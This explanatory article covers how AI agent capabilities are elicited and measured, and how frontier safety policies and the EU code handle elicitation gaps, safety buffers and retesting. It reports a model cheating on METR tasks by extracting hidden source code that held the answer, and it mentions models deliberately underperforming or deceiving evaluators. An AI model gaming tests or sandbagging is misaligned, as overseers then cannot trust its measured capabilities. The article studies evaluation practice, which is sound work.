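METR replies to the critics that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas its tasks allow no human input. That is a plausible reason for the lack of an advantage. It also means the experiment can't measure what a skilled person could achieve by correcting the agent as it works, and some forms of misuse would involve this kind of correction.

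Other researchers have reported larger differences, including gaps of up to 28 points in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The size of the gap depends heavily on the weakest agent in the comparison. If that agent's prompt does not list the tools it can use, a better scaffold may gain many points just by listing them. METR would call the original problem a spurious failure and fix it before measuring anything. Its February comparison started from scaffolds it had already used on many models, which left fewer such mistakes to correct.

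How much the scaffold appears to matter also depends on the measure. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. On a tight token budget, the less efficient scaffolds could fail more often, so two scaffolds with similar success rates in one study could have very different rates in another.

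Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing the computing resources given to a test can shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. To attribute a small gain to a scaffold, evaluators therefore have to keep both the model and the computing resources the same.

### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

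All these comparisons need tasks that agents sometimes fail. In early 2026, METR (2026) reported that the best models could do nearly every task in its newly expanded test suite. With so few failures, the curve used to estimate the time horizon has little data near the 50% success point. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the human completion times for many of the longest tasks are only guesses. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

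Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make. Having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Cheating has also become a bigger problem. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

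| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about 40%. An agent that cheats on a task might still be able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can hide ability, just as an uncorrected spurious failure can. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, which would make this partly an elicitation problem.

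METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

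In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models designed evaluations and METR's staff graded them. The staff found none of the designs useful, although METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 just above its bar for this work, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

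Elicitation is slower on open-ended tasks because an expert has to read each attempt, whereas evaluators can try dozens of prompts and scaffolds on a programming task that a computer marks automatically. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on open-ended tasks will remain difficult to establish.

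## What safety policies require

Companies have to decide when a model needs stronger protection, even when these measurements are uncertain. Many have explained how in a frontier safety policy, a published set of commitments on which capabilities trigger which precautions. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

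A policy can account for the elicitation gap in three ways. It can require strong elicitation before the test, set the warning threshold below the capability level the company considers dangerous, or require a new test after a set time or a set increase in training compute.

Each of these requirements can fail. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its own team works on the agent for a month and reaches 35%, so the company releases the model. Two months later, a customer builds a better scaffold and reaches 55%. The team made a serious effort at elicitation but missed that scaffold. A warning threshold of 40% would not have helped, because the team's score was below that too. A threshold of 30% would have caught this model, but also others that nobody could ever have pushed past 40%. A rule to retest every six months would have revealed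 the problem four months after the customer found it. A rule to retest after a fourfold increase in training compute would never have applied, because the model itself had not changed.

The table compares the latest versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI).

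| Document | Elicitation | Buffer | New assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No specific standard | None | Risk report every 3–6 months |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Strongest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds | No number | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "Appropriate" scaffolding and computation | "Safety buffer", no number | No fixed interval |
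| EU code, 10 July 2025 | At least the state of the art | "Appropriate" margin, no number | At least every six months for a company's most capable models |

### Elicitation before the test

OpenAI makes the most specific promise of the three companies. It aims to measure what the attacker in its threat model could get the AI model to do. It therefore tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also fine-tune the model for the test, since attackers could do the same. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI can either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI published its first framework in December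 2023 and lists a more detailed approach to elicitation among the changes in version 2.

The framework has a weak point in its treatment of post-training. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has judged to be below its "High" threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This rule is sensible for small updates to a finished product, but it depends on OpenAI noticing when an update is not small, since OpenAI's own fine-tuning produced the large gain in METR's experiment.

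Google DeepMind makes a weaker commitment, saying it will "seek to apply" appropriate scaffolding, computation and other augmentations to test the kinds of systems that people are likely to build with the model. Version 3.0 of its policy, from September 2025, did not mention computation at the time of use. The addition is useful because reasoning models can improve a great deal when given longer to work.

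Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google itself, so it may judge a model partly by how much it speeds up the company's own work. This is a reasonable way to narrow the elicitation gap, since the researchers have a strong incentive to get the most out of the model. But the evidence comes late, because Google DeepMind defines one of its two thresholds for AI research as a substantial acceleration that has already happened.

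Anthropic has moved away from specific elicitation rules. Its first policy, in September 2023, called for using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries. In the version in force from May 2025, which METR quotes, Anthropic still made some specific promises. It would test models without the safety training that might hide their abilities, and consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

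Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current text contains none of these requirements. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability tests, and to report the results publicly. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that neither users nor anyone who steals the weights will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument would have to address elicitation to be convincing, but Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

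METR found provisions on elicitation in seven of the twelve policies, counting Anthropic on the basis of its 2025 version. These commitments vary widely in strength. Microsoft says it will extrapolate its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about, while Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" without explaining, in the passage METR quotes, how it will carry them out. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, uses elicitation in its full evaluations. Before those, it presumes that its model is below the threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already cleared. That presumption could be wrong if G42's model scored lower only because less work had gone into its prompts and scaffold.

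### Buffers without numbers

Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in the October 2024 revision. Under that revision, Anthropic relied on informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's performance, and required an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold. The 2026 text doesn't have a buffer either.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protection. An alert threshold is meant to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind may adjust the alert threshold if progress speeds up, or if a model has crossed the threshold but the company concludes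 that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

METR's example protocol also starts from a cautious threshold. However, METR wanted independent experts to examine any new tests that follow, whereas Google DeepMind brings in outside experts "as needed". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

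OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to account for the uncertainty of elicitation, but doesn't say how. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, it also promises "appropriate safety margins". As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

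In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

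Requiring precautions when a dangerous capability can't be ruled out has the same effect as a safety margin, because the precautions begin before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The size of that margin depends on how much evidence OpenAI needs to rule a capability out, which the framework leaves to the judgement of the company's safety advisers and leadership.

### When companies test again

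Anthropic originally had to reassess its models after three months of accumulated post-training enhancements. It extended this to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also had to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with how efficiently the developer uses it. Anthropic counted enhancements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. METR's experiment was meant to help measure that effect.

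Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly available models and some internal ones. Each report must present evidence of what the models can do. Anthropic does not say that it will repeat the elicitation for every report, so an older model could appear in several reports based on the same tests.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually run a new assessment after making a change themselves. OpenAI may reassess a model when it enables fine-tuning or releases the weights, and Google DeepMind looks for meaningful new capabilities in later versions of a model. But a customer can build a better scaffold without any change to the model or the terms of its release. To catch such cases, OpenAI says it monitors progress in elicitation and repeats its evaluations "as needed", while Google DeepMind may test more often if its buffer no longer looks adequate.

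Some companies still set fixed intervals for evaluations when METR made its comparison. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Microsoft promised an initial check at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools.

### The European code

On paper, the EU code has the strictest elicitation standard of the four documents. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a test understates a model's abilities or that the model deceives the evaluators. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolding, tools and more computation during the test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation also has to match what potential attackers could do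 and how people are expected to use the model.

The code exempts lighter evaluations from the elicitation standard. Companies run these throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a set time or amount of compute. A company must do a full assessment before it puts a model on the market and whenever it has to update its report to the EU's AI Office, which for its most capable models is at least every six months. Assessments on this schedule would have covered the better scaffold in the hacking example, though only after a delay.

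The code leaves the size of the safety margin to the company. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in a document that serves as its public summary of how it follows the code. METR's (2025) template policy, drawn mainly from the code, uses the same phrase.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements. A developer that ignores the code's elicitation standard therefore doesn't automatically break the law, but it needs another way to convince the European Commission that it has assessed its model properly. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements by demanding information, seeking access to models or ordering recalls.

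California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. METR's comparison lists no provision on elicitation in the law. If there is none, the law requires only the elicitation that a developer commits to in its own framework.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a developer has done enough elicitation. The published results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, are an example. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' reports with the EU code's elicitation standard and found that Anthropic had varied the computation available to the model, with flexible token limits in hacking tests and up to five attempts on some questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

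If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But extra attempts don't help if the model always fails for the same reason, such as a missing tool. To tell whether the elicitation was sufficient, an outsider would need to know why the remaining attempts failed, which other methods the team tried, and whether scores were still rising when the team stopped.

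In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR answered the last of these questions for computation, but even METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurances about techniques only OpenAI knew. Readers of a developer's report can usually see which kinds of elicitation the developer used, but not how much ability those methods missed.

Outside review could help. Anthropic sometimes gives independent reviewers a nearly complete version of its risk report and lets them publish their criticism. Its current policy requires this only if the report has major redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a review. The reviewers can ask questions, but the policy does not promise them access to the model. Without it, they could point out that the elicitation looks weak but could not show what stronger elicitation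 would find. OpenAI works with outside evaluators when suitable ones are available and it decides that a model needs deeper testing.

### How far METR influenced the policies

METR influenced the idea of a frontier safety policy. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and Google DeepMind links to METR's index of company policies.

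Neither reference is to the March 2024 experiment, and there is little sign that it shaped the rules on elicitation. Anthropic had adopted its 1% rule and its buffer six months earlier, and OpenAI's first framework also came before METR's release. Anthropic later required basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. This closely resembles METR's guidelines, but the passage does not cite them, and Anthropic and METR may have reached the same conclusion independently from testing similar models.

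METR cites the experiment in its comparison of safety policies as evidence that prompts, tools and extra computation can affect an agent's performance. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the gain from METR's own work on the agent was not statistically significant.

### The dispute over numbers

The best reason for a policy to state the margin as a number is that the company then can't choose it after seeing the score. In METR's example protocol, a 0.2-level difference in the margin determined whether a company had to take precautions. A company under pressure to release its model would be tempted to choose the smaller margin. If the company published both the margin and the score, employees, regulators and rivals could check whether it had followed its policy.

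Anthropic's 1% rule was easy to check, but the company could have met it by using the compute on methods that did not work. Anthropic said it dropped its numbers because new research can make a specific method outdated and because the science of evaluation is not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

That prediction is uncertain. In the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, defensible annual gains range from fourfold to fortyfold in equivalent training compute. If improvement is steady, a buffer has to cover the annual factor raised to the power of the interval in years. With their central estimate of a tenfold annual gain and a six-month interval, the buffer has to cover a gain of 10^0.5, or about 3.2-fold.

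| Annual gain | Buffer for 3 months | Buffer for 6 months | Buffer for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 40 times | 2.5 | 6.3 | 40 |

If Anthropic's old sixfold buffer is read as a multiple of training compute, it would have covered six months of progress in all but the most extreme case. A tenfold annual gain would have left a factor of about 1.9 for a larger model and for techniques that the evaluators missed. The choice of estimate matters less over shorter intervals, since the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of ten over a year but by less than two over three months. Anthropic doubled its testing interval in the same revision that removed the buffer, so more progress could go unmeasured between tests, although it may have gained better tests in return.

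These figures are too rough to write into a policy, and nobody has shown how to convert them into points on a test of dangerous abilities. Progress is also uneven. Early reasoning models gained about as much from a single new training method as the forecast's central estimate for a whole year.

A company could commit to a margin in advance without making it permanent, by publishing the margin and the reasons for it before each round of tests. OpenAI already does part of this internally by deciding, before it runs its automated tests, which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It promises to publish its results and reasoning for major releases, but it does not promise to publish those scores before testing begins.
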